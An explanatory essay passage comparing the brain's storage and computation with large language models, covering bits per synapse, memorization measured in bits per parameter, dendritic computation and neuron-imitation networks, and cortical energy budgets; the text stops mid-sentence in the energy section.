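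The most serious problem is retrieval. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* distinguishes what an ideal observer could read from the synapses one by one from what a network can store and retrieve through its own activity. Memory depends on the second quantity, which is far smaller in known models. The classic example is the Hopfield network, in which every neuron connects to every other and a connection grows stronger when its two neurons are active together. Such a network can complete a pattern from a fragment, as a person might recall a song from its first few notes. In 1987 Daniel Amit and colleagues calculated that a Hopfield network of N neurons can store about 0.14N random patterns. Each pattern has N bits and the network has about N² synapses, so it stores only about 0.14 bits per synapse, even though each synapse can have a great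 many different strengths.

Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, calculated that simulated synapses with only a few possible strengths store about as much as synapses with continuous strengths when each neuron has about as many synapses as real neurons do. If the brain works similarly, going from a few sizes to 26 would add much less usable memory than the logarithm of the number of sizes implies.

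No one has measured how many bits a real synapse stores through learning. According to *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026), there was no general framework for measuring the information stored in a network's connections, as opposed to its activity. The preprint proposes one, but for an idealized Hopfield-type network.

Some of the publicity for these studies overstated the measured increase in storage. The Salk Institute's *Upgrading brain storage* (2024), a press release about the later study, quotes Terrence Sejnowski, the senior researcher on both papers, as saying that the brain can store "10 times more information than we previously thought". The tenfold increase is in the number of synapse sizes. In publicity for the 2015 paper, reprinted by Neuroscience News, Bartol spoke of "10 times more discrete sizes of synapses than previously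 thought", and the earlier estimate was one to two bits. Going from one or two bits to 4.7 increases the information by a factor of about two to five.

The 2015 result also led to a widely repeated claim that the brain's memory holds at least a petabyte, or 1,000 terabytes. At 4.7 bits per synapse, that would take 1.7 quadrillion synapses, about 11 times the usual estimate for the neocortex and twice the highest plausible total for the whole brain.

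### Bits per parameter in language models

Ordinary text is a poor test of what a model has memorized, because a model that knows English can predict much of it without having seen it before. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, instead trained small models on random tokens. These have no regularities to learn, so a model can predict them only if it has stored them. The researchers drew each token from a list of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits, and a 64-token sequence carried 704.

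They measured storage by compression. A program can use a model to encode a token in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A model that has learned nothing gives each token a probability of 1/2,048, so every token takes 11 bits. If training raises the probability to one half, the token takes 1 bit, and the model must be storing the other 10.

As the researchers increased the amount of data, the number of stored bits rose and then levelled off. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most 25 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter. About 36,000 of the sequences contain that much information. The average over all the models was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters, so doubling the precision increased storage by only 9 percent.

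These figures are a lower bound, because training may not find the best possible weights. They also come from models with at most 20 million parameters. Storage per parameter was roughly constant over the range the team tested, but applying the figures to a model with 2.8 trillion parameters assumes that it stays constant over a 140,000-fold increase in size.

In later experiments, the figure varied widely with the set-up. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the test with a 2.2-million-parameter model and got 3.95 bits per parameter. They then froze the model and trained only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. These weights stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits each, depending on how many there were and which part of the network they modified. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes an experiment with random labels that gave only about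 0.8 bits per parameter.

Facts are closer than random tokens to what people want a model to remember. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, which together contained about 48 bits, not counting the name. Models with one million to half a billion parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model would need about 260 million parameters to remember ten million of these people. After some further training, the models could use this knowledge to answer questions such as when a given person was born.

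The models stored 2 bits per parameter only after seeing each fact about 1,000 times, usually in different wording. After 100 times, they stored 1 bit. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were irrelevant text and the models saw each useful fact 100 times, they stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Marking the useful text with a special token at the start reduced the loss to a factor of two. A model trained on the open internet sees many facts only a few times, mixed with a lot of junk, so it probably stores far less than 2 bits of facts per parameter.

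Allen-Zhu and Li also tested mixture-of-experts models. One with 32 experts used only 8.8 percent of its parameters for each token but stored only 1.3 times less than an ordinary model of the same total size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, similarly found that the total number of parameters in released mixture-of-experts models predicted their recall of obscure facts better than the number used for each token. Across 100 models with known release dates, newer ones did not recall significantly more facts than older ones of the same size. Companies have made small models much better at reasoning, but they apparently have not increased the number of facts stored per parameter.

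Engineers often shrink a trained model by rounding its parameters to fewer bits. Rounding to 8 bits had almost no effect on how much knowledge Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored, but rounding to 4 bits cut it from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. A 4-bit parameter can in principle hold 2 bits of knowledge, but training had stored the knowledge in finer differences between parameters, which rounding erased. These models were trained at higher precision, and a model trained with 4-bit parameters from the start might store more. Rounding also affects some abilities more than others. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that after heavy rounding, small models can still write rare words that they can no longer define.

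A newer study, *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026), found that the number of random facts a small transformer can memorize grows exponentially with its width, the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token. The largest test had 49,920 facts about 16,640 invented entities. Each fact named one of these entities, which takes 14 bits, so the set contained about 700,000 bits. A model with only 4,617 parameters in its main layers memorized it perfectly. Those parameters can't have stored all of it, because that would take about 150 bits per parameter and the counting bound allows at most 16 bits for a 16-bit number.

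The rest of the information was in the model's embedding table, which holds 19 numbers for every entity. The table had about 316,000 parameters, 99 percent of the total. With these included, the model stored 2.2 bits per parameter. The six largest tests all gave between 2.04 and 2.19 bits, and the figure levelled off as the number of facts grew. These results support Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, even though the researchers trained for much longer and tuned the training more carefully than in earlier studies.

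### The two ceilings

The usual comparison multiplies the best-known figures for the number of connections and the bits each one stores. The neocortex's 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses at 4.7 bits each come to 7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 88 terabytes. A model's 2.8 × 10¹² parameters at 3.6 bits each come to 10¹³ bits, or about 1.3 terabytes. By this calculation, the brain's upper limit is about 70 times the model's.

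That comparison mixes two kinds of measurement. The brain's 4.7 bits reflect how many states a synapse can be in, while the model's 3.6 bits are how much information can be recovered from a trained network per parameter. The table compares measurements of the same kind.

| What the figure measures | Neocortex (150 trillion synapses) | Model (2.8 trillion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| States of one connection | 4.7 bits, 88 terabytes | 16 bits, 5.6 terabytes |
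| Best possible storage in a single simple unit (Gardner) | 2 bits, 38 terabytes | 2 bits, 0.7 terabytes |
| Random data a network gives back | 0.14 bits, 2.6 terabytes (Hopfield network, in theory) | 3.6 bits, 1.3 terabytes (measured) |
| Facts a network gives back | no measurement | 2 bits, 0.7 terabytes (measured) |

The neocortex holds 16 times as much as the model by number of states, but its advantage could shrink to a factor of two if we count only what a network can recall. By that second measure, a model with ten trillion parameters, storing 3.6 bits in each for a total of 4.5 terabytes, would hold more than the neocortex. But the Hopfield figure comes from a very simple learning rule that stores much less than Gardner's limit allows, and the brain may store much more than that figure implies.

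The brain would have to store less than 0.07 bits per synapse to fall below the model's 1.3 terabytes. That is half the Hopfield figure, so the brain probably has more storage capacity than a model of this size. But the advantage could be much smaller than 70-fold, and nobody can say how much smaller without a way to measure how much learned information a brain's synapses hold.

The model could also use only a small part of its 1.3 terabytes for facts such as dates and names. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that models have orders of magnitude less room for random facts than their number of parameters suggests, partly because grammar, common knowledge and other regularities take up most of the space. The same is surely true of the brain.

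### Storage outside synaptic strengths

The 88-terabyte ceiling holds only if the brain stores everything it learns in the strengths of its synapses. The brain can also grow and remove synapses, so which neurons are connected can carry information too. If a new synapse could form at any of 16 places, choosing one would record 4 bits, about as much as the synapse's strength stores.

The total information in the brain's wiring is much larger. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) estimates the computer storage needed for a complete map of the synapses, which would record the neurons each synapse links and, in fuller versions, its location and size. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so identifying the two neurons at each of 150 trillion synapses takes about 1.4 petabytes. But learning can't choose freely among all possible connections, because an axon can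 only reach cells it passes close to, and much of the layout forms before birth or follows a general plan. A complete map would therefore be far larger than the memories the wiring holds.

Another proposal involves astrocytes, star-shaped cells that are not neurons. Their fine branches wrap around synapses, and one astrocyte can touch many thousands of them. When a synapse is active, the calcium level in the branch around it can rise, and calcium can spread from one branch to another. Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov's *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory* (2023; journal version 2025) presents a mathematical model that stores memories in the strength of this flow between branches as well as in the synapses.

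In the model, N neurons all connected to one another have about N² synapses, each with its own process, and about N⁴ possible links between processes. The number of patterns such a network can store grows as N³, compared with about 0.14N for a Hopfield network. This is within the counting bound, because N³ patterns of N bits each make N⁴ bits, or around one bit for each link between processes. The gain comes from the number of links, which is about 100 million in a network with 100 neurons and 10,000 synapses.

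It is unknown whether real astrocytes could work this way. The model's full capacity requires calcium to flow between any two processes at a rate that the brain can adjust separately for each pair. No experiment has shown this. If calcium mostly spreads to nearby processes, the gain would be much smaller. For example, if each process exchanged calcium with only ten neighbours, there would be ten links per synapse. At one bit per link, the neocortex would gain about 190 terabytes, roughly twice the most its synapses could store.

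## Recordings and simulations of single neurons

Counting synapses ignores what a neuron does with its inputs after they arrive. If one neuron computes as much as a whole artificial network, comparing synapses with parameters underestimates the brain's capacity. Wright and colleagues allow for this in their figure of 10¹⁸ parameters, which is higher than the number of synapses. A 2021 study offers one way to reach roughly that figure. It took an artificial network with about 10 million parameters to imitate one simulated rat neuron, and multiplying that by 86 billion neurons gives 8.6 × 10¹⁷.

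That multiplication treats expressivity as storage capacity. It also relies on an estimate that later work cut by a factor of more than a thousand.

### Branches and neighbouring inputs

Neuroscientists call an artificial unit a point neuron because it treats the cell as if all its synapses were in one place. If all its weights are equal, any two active inputs have the same effect as any other two.

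A pyramidal cell, the main excitatory neuron of the cortex, has thousands of synapses spread over a tree of dendrites. In layers 2 and 3 of the human neocortex, the dendrites of one such cell have an average total length of 11.6 millimetres, against 5.5 in rodents, according to *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*. Voltage leaks away as it travels, so distant branches affect each other only weakly and each can process its own inputs before the cell body combines the results. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* contrasts the point neuron with a cell of this kind. In simplified form, the branching cell computes

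output = f(v₁g(S₁) + v₂g(S₂) + … + vₘg(Sₘ)),

where S₁ is the weighted sum of the inputs on branch 1, v₁ is the strength with which that branch affects the cell body, and g is the response of a branch to its own total. If g is a straight line, the formula reduces to a point neuron, because a sum of sums is just a sum. Branches therefore matter to the computation only if g bends.

NMDA receptors are the main reason it does. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex release the chemical glutamate, and two kinds of receptor respond to it. AMPA receptors let in current whenever glutamate binds to them. NMDA receptors also need the voltage around them to be raised already, because a magnesium ion otherwise plugs the channel. Their effect builds up in steps:

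1. One synapse becomes active by itself. Its AMPA receptors let in a little current, the local voltage rises slightly, and most of its NMDA channels stay plugged.
2. Several neighbours on the same branch become active within a few tens of milliseconds, and their small voltage rises add up.
3. The higher voltage drives the magnesium out of the channels. More current flows in, the voltage rises further, and more channels open.
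4. The branch produces a large local pulse called an NMDA spike. Further inputs to that branch now add little, because most of the available channels are already open.

Jones, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination*, use a formula for this behaviour that Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues developed and later experiments supported. A branch with voltage V, on a scale from 0 to 1, passes on V unchanged up to a threshold b. Above the threshold it passes on

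b + (1 − b) × tanh(m(V − b)/(1 − b)),

where m sets how steeply the response rises. Suppose b is 0.3, m is 3, and each input raises a branch's voltage by 0.2. Two inputs on different branches pass on 0.2 each, or 0.4 together. On the same branch they raise the voltage to 0.4 and pass on 0.58. Five inputs on one branch pass on almost exactly 1, no more than they would if they were spread out. The effect of an input thus depends on how many of its neighbours are active.

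Jones and colleagues tested whether simulated neurons could use this property. They generated signals on 200 channels, divided into blocks of ten. The correlation was 0.9 between channels in the same block and 0.3 between channels in different blocks. The four classes of signal differed only in which channels belonged together, so no single channel carried information about the class, and no weighted sum followed by one nonlinearity could tell the classes apart. Each of the four neurons, one per class, had a small tree of branches with 140 excitatory and 140 inhibitory synapses. Training could change a synapse's strength and also move it to another branch.

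The neurons learned the task well only when they had nonlinear branch responses, movable synapses and a realistic kind of inhibition that divides a branch's excitation instead of subtracting from it. Input channels that tend to be active together push a shared branch over its threshold more often than unrelated channels do, so the branch can detect their correlation. Shuffling the learned connections lowered performance, which shows that their arrangement mattered. But the shuffle changed more than the grouping of related inputs, so the experiment doesn't prove that the grouping alone was responsible.

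### A neuron as a two-layer network

In 2003 Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel simulated a pyramidal cell with active dendrites and found that a two-layer artificial network could closely approximate its responses, as *Avoiding Catastrophe* recounts. The dendritic branches act as the first layer's units and the cell body as the second layer's only unit.

Modeling a neuron as a two-layer network makes it more expressive but adds very few parameters. A point neuron with 10,000 synapses has 10,000 weights. If the same synapses sit on 40 branches, the two-layer version needs one more weight for each branch, or 10,040 in all. In this model, one neuron is equivalent to 41 artificial units but has only 0.4 percent more parameters than synapses.

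*Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reviews a 2020 experiment in which Albert Gidon and colleagues recorded from the cell body and main upper dendrite of human neurons in layers 2 and 3, using tissue from patients who had surgery for epilepsy or a tumour. The dendrites produced a kind of calcium pulse that nobody had described before. The pulses were largest when the stimulus was just strong enough to trigger them, and shrank as it got stronger.

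The team put this behaviour into a detailed computer model of the cell. In the model, either of two input pathways alone set off the pulse, but both together did not. This is the exclusive-or function, which takes three ordinary threshold units to compute. A single unit can compute it if its response falls again at high input. With weights of 1 and 1, the weighted sum is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on, so a response that peaks at 1 and returns to zero at 2 gives the right answer in every case.

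The recordings established the shape of the response, but the exclusive-or computation was demonstrated in the model, and nobody has observed a human neuron using it in a living brain. The gain in size would also be small, because a dendrite that can compute exclusive-or is equivalent to a few artificial units, far fewer than the thousands assumed in the large multipliers.

### Imitating one rat neuron

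The large multipliers come from attempts to copy everything a neuron does. The best-known is a 2021 study by Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, reprinted in Beniaguev's doctoral thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023). They took an existing simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex, which solves thousands of equations for the currents in each small piece of dendrite. They fed it random input spikes for more than 200 hours of simulated time and recorded its voltage and output spikes. They then trained artificial networks to predict from the recent inputs whether the cell would fire in a given millisecond.

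The researchers scored each network by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the network gives a higher chance of firing to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They counted any network above 0.991 as a good copy.

They first checked the method on a much simpler model neuron, which sums its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires at a threshold. One hidden unit copied it with an AUC of 0.997, so the method doesn't make every neuron look complicated. The layer-5 cell needed a much larger network. The one described in most detail had seven layers of 128 channels each and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. Of the 75 networks they trained on this cell, the successful ones had five to eight layers.

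The team then removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell and raised its input rate so that it fired as often as before. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units, given 43 milliseconds of input, reached an AUC of 0.9913. Most of the depth needed to imitate the original cell therefore came from NMDA receptors acting across the dendritic tree. In a separate test of a single branch with nine synapses, four hidden units were enough. One of them responded most strongly when inputs arrived in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body.

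Beniaguev, Segev and London describe the size of their network as an upper bound, since a smaller network might perform as well. They hoped the bound was fairly tight, but it was not.

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, matched the same simulated cell with 8,104 parameters. The earlier network had no memory, so it had to reprocess the whole window of past inputs for each prediction. Spieler and colleagues gave their model a small set of internal values that decay slowly, much as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a real cell. Every millisecond, a small network updates these values from the new inputs. They then grouped the inputs into branches and added them up within each branch, which cut the number of parameters about sevenfold with no loss of accuracy. The grouping relied on knowing which synapses were neighbours, and the model did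 worse when the researchers ignored that information.

The table shows how much the results depend on the choice of imitator. The simulated cell has 1,278 inputs, and the last column gives each result multiplied by the neocortex's 16.3 billion neurons.

| Imitating network | Parameters for one cell | Parameters per input | Total for the neocortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (2021) | about 10 million | 7,800 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
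| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | 208 | 4.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Leaky memory neuron | 53,000 | 41 | 8.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Leaky memory neuron with branches | 8,104 | 6.3 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Smallest version that still passed | 5,329 | 4.2 | 8.7 × 10¹³ |

All five networks pass the same test on the same cell, so most of the difference between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁴ comes from how the networks are designed. The last two totals are close to the number of synapses in the neocortex, but this is partly a coincidence, because real human neurons have several times more synapses than the simulated cell has inputs.

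The smallest version allows a better estimate. Its 45 branches receive 65 inputs each, so 2,925 of its parameters are input weights and about 2,400 are left for everything else the cell does. Adding 2,400 parameters per neuron to the neocortex's 150 trillion synapses gives about 190 trillion parameters, an increase of a quarter. Even if a human cell needed ten times as many internal parameters as this model, the total would be about 540 trillion, or 3.6 times the number of synapses. Both totals count every cortical neuron as a large pyramidal cell, which many are not, so they are probably too high.

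The figure of 8.6 × 10¹⁷ includes the cerebellum, which inflates the total much more, because even each tiny granule cell there is assigned 10 million parameters.

### Human and rat neurons

The imitation studies used a rat cell, and human cells are probably more complex. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, published in 2018, proposes measuring a cell's complexity by how many NMDA spikes can occur in it at once without affecting one another. Shapira and colleagues report that simulated cells from layers 2 and 3 can have about 25 such spikes in humans and 14 in rats. The 2018 paper calls this count a lower bound, because branches that aren't active at the same moment can act separately even when they are close together.

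A newer measure uses the difficulty of imitation itself. In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, Ido Aizenbud and colleagues train artificial networks to imitate rat and human cells from several cortical layers. Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, the data page for the version published in 2026, covers 24 simulated neurons and gives the formula for the index:

index = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

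The network always has three layers of 128 channels. A cell scores higher when the network copies it less accurately, with a score of 0.5 for an AUC of 0.99 and 1 for an AUC of 0.9. Human pyramidal cells scored significantly higher than rat cells. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to the larger membrane area of human dendrites, their branching pattern, and denser and more sharply voltage-dependent NMDA receptors.

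The evidence about the receptors is not unanimous. *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* cites a 2022 study that does not fit the claim, and Shapira and colleagues note that it is uncertain whether all human neurons produce NMDA spikes. The index also measures how hard a cell is for one kind of network to imitate. That kind needed about 10 million parameters for the rat cell, while a better design needed about 8,000. The index can still rank cells by difficulty, but it can't tell us how many parameters are needed to imitate a human cell.

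### Learned numbers and inherited machinery

Most of the parameters needed to imitate a neuron describe the shape of its dendrites and the behaviour of its channels, so even a correct count of them would not measure how much the neuron can learn. Beniaguev, Segev and London write that in a cortex made of such neurons, learning would mainly change the input layer of the network that imitates each neuron, while the weights of the hidden layers would stay fixed.

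Suppose the units of a network apply a sine curve to their weighted sums. An ordinary network would need many straight pieces to approximate that curve. With 100 pieces and three parameters per piece, that comes to about 300 parameters per sine unit. But a network with a million sine units doesn't store 300 million extra parameters' worth of learned information, because the curve is the same in every unit and training never changes it.

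The same reasoning applies to neurons if cells of one type share most of their machinery. According to Beniaguev's thesis, an animal's brain appears to have only several hundred types of neuron. Describing the machinery of 500 types, at a wasteful 10 million parameters each, would take 5 billion parameters, a thirty-thousandth of the number of synapses in the neocortex. Cells of the same type differ in shape, but differences that arise by chance during growth contain no information about the world.

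Some of what happens inside a neuron does change with experience:

- **Branch strength.** Beniaguev describes a 2008 experiment in which stimulating a branch while the cell fired altered the potassium channels of that branch. A cell has dozens of branches and thousands of synapses, so one adjustable number per branch adds about one percent.
- **Position.** In a point neuron it makes no difference where a synapse sits, but on a branching cell it does. Yoon (2024), in *Geometrical determinant of nonlinear synaptic integration in human cortical pyramidal neurons*, found that the threshold at which inputs begin to reinforce one another depends on their distance from the cell's main upper dendrite. A free choice among 25 separate compartments would record up to 4.6 bits.
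- **Repeated contacts.** Beniaguev also modelled neurons in which each incoming axon forms several synapses at different distances from the cell body. They could learn three times as many precisely timed output spikes per axon as a standard model neuron. Some of that gain must come simply from having more synapses.

Position has the largest of these effects. At most, it would about double the ceiling of 4.7 bits per synapse, and the paths of the axons also limit the choice of position. Shapira and colleagues report a larger difference between species. A formula that accounts for compartments and synapses gives human cells ten times the memory capacity of rodent cells. The formula describes ideal storage, and part of the gain comes from human cells having more synapses, which the anatomical counts already include.

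The extra expressivity could still be useful. *What can a neuron compute*, a 2026 preprint, trains a detailed simulation of a rat layer-5 cell. It first trains an artificial network to copy the cell's behavior to the millisecond, then uses backpropagation through that copy to adjust the strengths and positions of the cell's synapses. The trained cell classified images and sounds far more accurately than a point neuron or a simple model that fires at a threshold. The cell's inherited machinery therefore lets learned synapses do things that the same synapses could not do on a point neuron. The result shows what a neuron could do with the right settings, but not that a living brain can find them, since it may have no counterpart to backpropagation.

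### How far simple summation goes

Neurons may also seldom use much of their expressivity. Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions* with a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from layers 2 and 3. They gave it input patterns like those in a living brain and tried to predict the voltage at the cell body with models of increasing complexity. A model that summed all the inputs linearly and then applied one nonlinearity for the whole dendritic tree already predicted much of the response. That model is essentially an artificial unit whose inputs fade over time.

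*Model reduction as interpretability*, a researcher's post on LessWrong, similarly reduces a detailed simulated neuron to a short recipe. The recipe adds up the active synapses, weighting each by its location and how recently it was active, subtracts a penalty if the cell has just fired, and passes the result through a single nonlinearity. A typical weight describes how much an excitatory synapse 300 micrometres from the cell body, active 4 milliseconds ago, affects the chance of a spike now.

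These results don't necessarily conflict with the five-to-eight-layer network. Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted voltage in one type of cell, while Beniaguev, Segev and London set a demanding standard for predicting spikes to the millisecond in another. A simple sum can get most of the voltage right and still miss when a branch pushes the cell past its firing threshold. The branching version of the leaky memory neuron also uses plain sums within each branch, which suggests that the complexity comes mainly from how the cell combines its branches over time.

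*How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (2026) argues that how complex a neuron looks depends on how finely one observes it, just as a coastline's measured length depends on the ruler. A simple formula may predict a neuron's coarse behaviour well, but quite different internal computations can produce that same behaviour.

How much a neuron's nonlinear branches add also depends on its inputs. In the task that Jones and colleagues designed, a weighted sum followed by one nonlinearity was useless because all the information was in the correlations between inputs. If the brain mostly sends a neuron signals that a weighted sum can handle, the neuron's extra abilities will rarely make a difference. If learning groups related synapses on the same branches, as experiments in the cortex and hippocampus suggest, nonlinear branch responses will matter more than they do for scattered inputs. Settling this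 would require recording from thousands of synapses on one neuron while an animal uses what it has learned.

### Dendrites in artificial networks

If dendrites make each synapse more useful, artificial networks with dendrites should need fewer parameters. Chavlis and Poirazi (2024) built such networks for image classification in *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*. Each branch receives only a sample of the inputs, and each unit combines only its own branches. An ordinary layer with 1,000 inputs and 100 units needs 100,000 weights because every unit receives every input. If each unit instead has ten branches that receive 20 inputs each, the layer needs 20,000 input weights and 1,000 branch weights.

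Their networks outperformed standard ones on several image tasks with significantly fewer trainable parameters, and were less prone to memorizing the training images at the expense of performance on new ones. This is the best argument for counting a synapse as more than one parameter, since the reduction is in the parameters that training adjusts. But the result concerns performance on particular tasks. With fewer parameters, the smaller network has less room to store arbitrary facts, even if it recognizes images better. The image tasks are also tiny compared with the training of a language model, so the reduction may not carry over.

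*Avoiding Catastrophe* reports that networks with simulated dendrites learned several tasks by trial and error far better than an ordinary three-layer network with 500,000 more parameters. The dendrites respond to the current task and so help determine which units are active. The ordinary network did worse because changes that helped with one task spoiled its performance on another. Language models can learn many tasks at once from mixed data without this problem, so the result is more relevant to how a brain could learn one thing after another than to how much it can store.

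Making each unit more complex also has a drawback when all its parameters have to be learned. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, varied the number and complexity of leaky memory neurons in a network. Increasing either one improved performance at predicting Wikipedia text one character at a time. With a fixed number of parameters, though, the best networks had neurons of intermediate complexity. When the number of parameters in a layer quadrupled, the best design went from 512 neurons with 15 memory values each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each. Very simple neurons passed on noisy signals, while very complex ones used so many parameters that the network had too few neurons.

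This optimum may not apply to the brain, which inherits most of the machinery inside its neurons rather than learning it from data. Extra complexity within a cell could then be more useful to a brain than to an artificial network, especially since every spike uses energy. That would help explain how a brain computes so much with the cells it has, but it would not make 150 trillion adjustable synapses equivalent to 10¹⁸ learned parameters.

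## Energy budgets of the brain

An adult brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about 20 percent of its energy, roughly 20 watts. Concentrating hard barely raises the brain's energy use. According to *The restless brain*, a task often adds less than 5 percent to what the brain uses at rest. Because the supply hardly varies, extra activity in one group of neurons has to be offset by less activity in others. A brain can therefore have many more connections than it can use at any one moment.

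### The cost of a spike

Cells pay for almost everything with ATP, a small molecule that they make from glucose and break down to release energy. A neuron's biggest expense is pumping. When it fires or receives a signal, sodium ions rush in, and a pump in the membrane pushes them out again at a cost of one ATP molecule for every three ions. Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, used this exchange rate to turn rodent anatomy and electrical recordings into an energy bill:

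1. At one synapse, a vesicle (a packet of glutamate) opens receptors that let in about 400,000 sodium ions. Pumping them out takes about 137,000 ATP. Releasing the vesicle, recycling its contents and a few smaller jobs bring the total to 164,000.
2. One spike travels along about 4 centimetres of axon and spreads into the cell body and dendrites. Charging that much membrane takes at least 288 million sodium ions. Attwell and Laughlin multiplied this by four, because the currents in and out of the cell overlap and partly cancel. The result is 384 million ATP.
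3. The spike reaches about 8,000 synapses, and about a quarter of them release a vesicle. That adds 2,000 × 164,000, or 328 million ATP, so each spike costs about 710 million in all.
4. A silent neuron and its supporting cell need another 444 million ATP per second to maintain their resting voltage.
5. At 4 spikes per second, the neuron therefore uses about 3.3 billion ATP per second.

At 92 million neurons per cubic centimetre of rodent cortex, signalling would use an estimated 30 micromoles of ATP per gram of tissue per minute. Measurements of glucose use in rats imply a total of 33 to 50 micromoles, which leaves some for upkeep unrelated to signalling. The agreement is encouraging but could be partly luck, because published values for the strength of a cortical synapse differ by more than a factor of ten, and the estimate used a firing rate of 4 spikes per second, the highest of the available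 averages.

The multiplier of four came from the squid giant axon and was too high for mammalian cortical neurons, where recordings put it at only 1.24. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) recalculated the budget with the new value in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*. The share of signalling energy used by spikes fell from 47 to 21 percent, while the share used by receptors at synapses rose from 34 to 50 percent. In the corrected budget, the largest part of the energy use that a spike causes depends on how many synapses it reaches. The 2025 review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that earlier work may have underestimated the energy used to recycle vesicles, so the budget may still be too low for that item.

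### How many neurons can be active

Human neurons have longer branches and more synapses than rodent ones, so their spikes use more energy. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) assumed that each neuron has 17,500 synapses and that a spike triggers neurotransmitter release at half of them. The paper's estimate was 2.4 billion ATP molecules per spike, more than three times the rodent figure.

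He then asked how many such spikes the human cortex can afford. It uses about 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP per minute. Half of that goes on work other than pumping ions, and resting voltages take most of the other half, which leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ for spikes. Pumping after one spike takes 2.2 billion ATP, and the cortex has about 19 billion neurons, so the average neuron can fire

3.9 × 10²⁰ / (2.2 × 10⁹ × 1.9 × 10¹⁰ × 60) ≈ 0.16 times per second,

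or once every six seconds. A neuron that sends a strong signal fires about 10 times in 200 milliseconds, a rate of 50 per second. The budget thus pays for strong signals from only one neuron in 312, even if all the others stay silent.

Two of Lennie's inputs now look too high. He used the squid multiplier, and he assumed 17,500 synapses per neuron, whereas the stereological count of 150 trillion synapses implies about 8,000. Correcting both raises the firing rate that the brain's energy supply can sustain to about 0.4 spikes per second, enough for about one neuron in 120 to signal strongly at once. Even with extreme assumptions, all chosen to lower the estimated energy per spike, Lennie got 0.94 spikes per second, enough for only about one neuron in 53.

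Some regions can be busier than this if others are quieter. Glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about half when people go from darkness to a flickering scene. Lennie calculated that this could support strong signals from between 1 in 63 and 1 in 25 of the neurons there. The whole cortex could not sustain that level of activity. A tenfold rise in its average firing rate would more than double its energy use, and an average of 13 spikes per second would take more energy than the entire body normally uses. Lennie suggests that people need attention partly because the cortex has to direct limited energy to the task at hand.

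A brain in which few neurons fire at once can still represent a very large number of patterns, because information is carried by which neurons are active. Attwell and Laughlin give the example of a brain that has to distinguish 100 situations. With one neuron for each, it needs 100 neurons, of which one is active at a time. If it uses pairs instead, 15 neurons are enough, because there are 105 ways to choose two of them. If an active neuron uses twice as much energy as a silent one, the first scheme uses 101 units of energy and the second uses 17, about a sixfold saving. A scheme with three active neurons out of ten uses 13 units.

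### Sending signals and combining them

Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, divide the human energy budget differently. They count spikes and transmitter release as communication, and only what a neuron does with its inputs as computation. They estimate that the cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication, 35 times as much. This ratio depends on how the two categories are defined, and Howarth and colleagues' shares do not convert directly into them. Levy and Calvert also found that neurons use about 10⁸ times more energy per bit of computation than the theoretical ideal.

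Computer chips can also use far more energy moving data than computing with it. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers can take about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, about 64,000 times as much. A synapse avoids this fetch because it stores its strength where it acts on the signal, but the brain still uses energy to carry the signal there.

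### Synaptic events per joule

The average cost of using a connection follows from a few round numbers. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, takes 86 billion neurons, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, an average of 0.7 spikes per second and a power of 20 watts. Every spike reaches all of a neuron's outgoing synapses, so the number of neurons cancels out, and the lower estimate is

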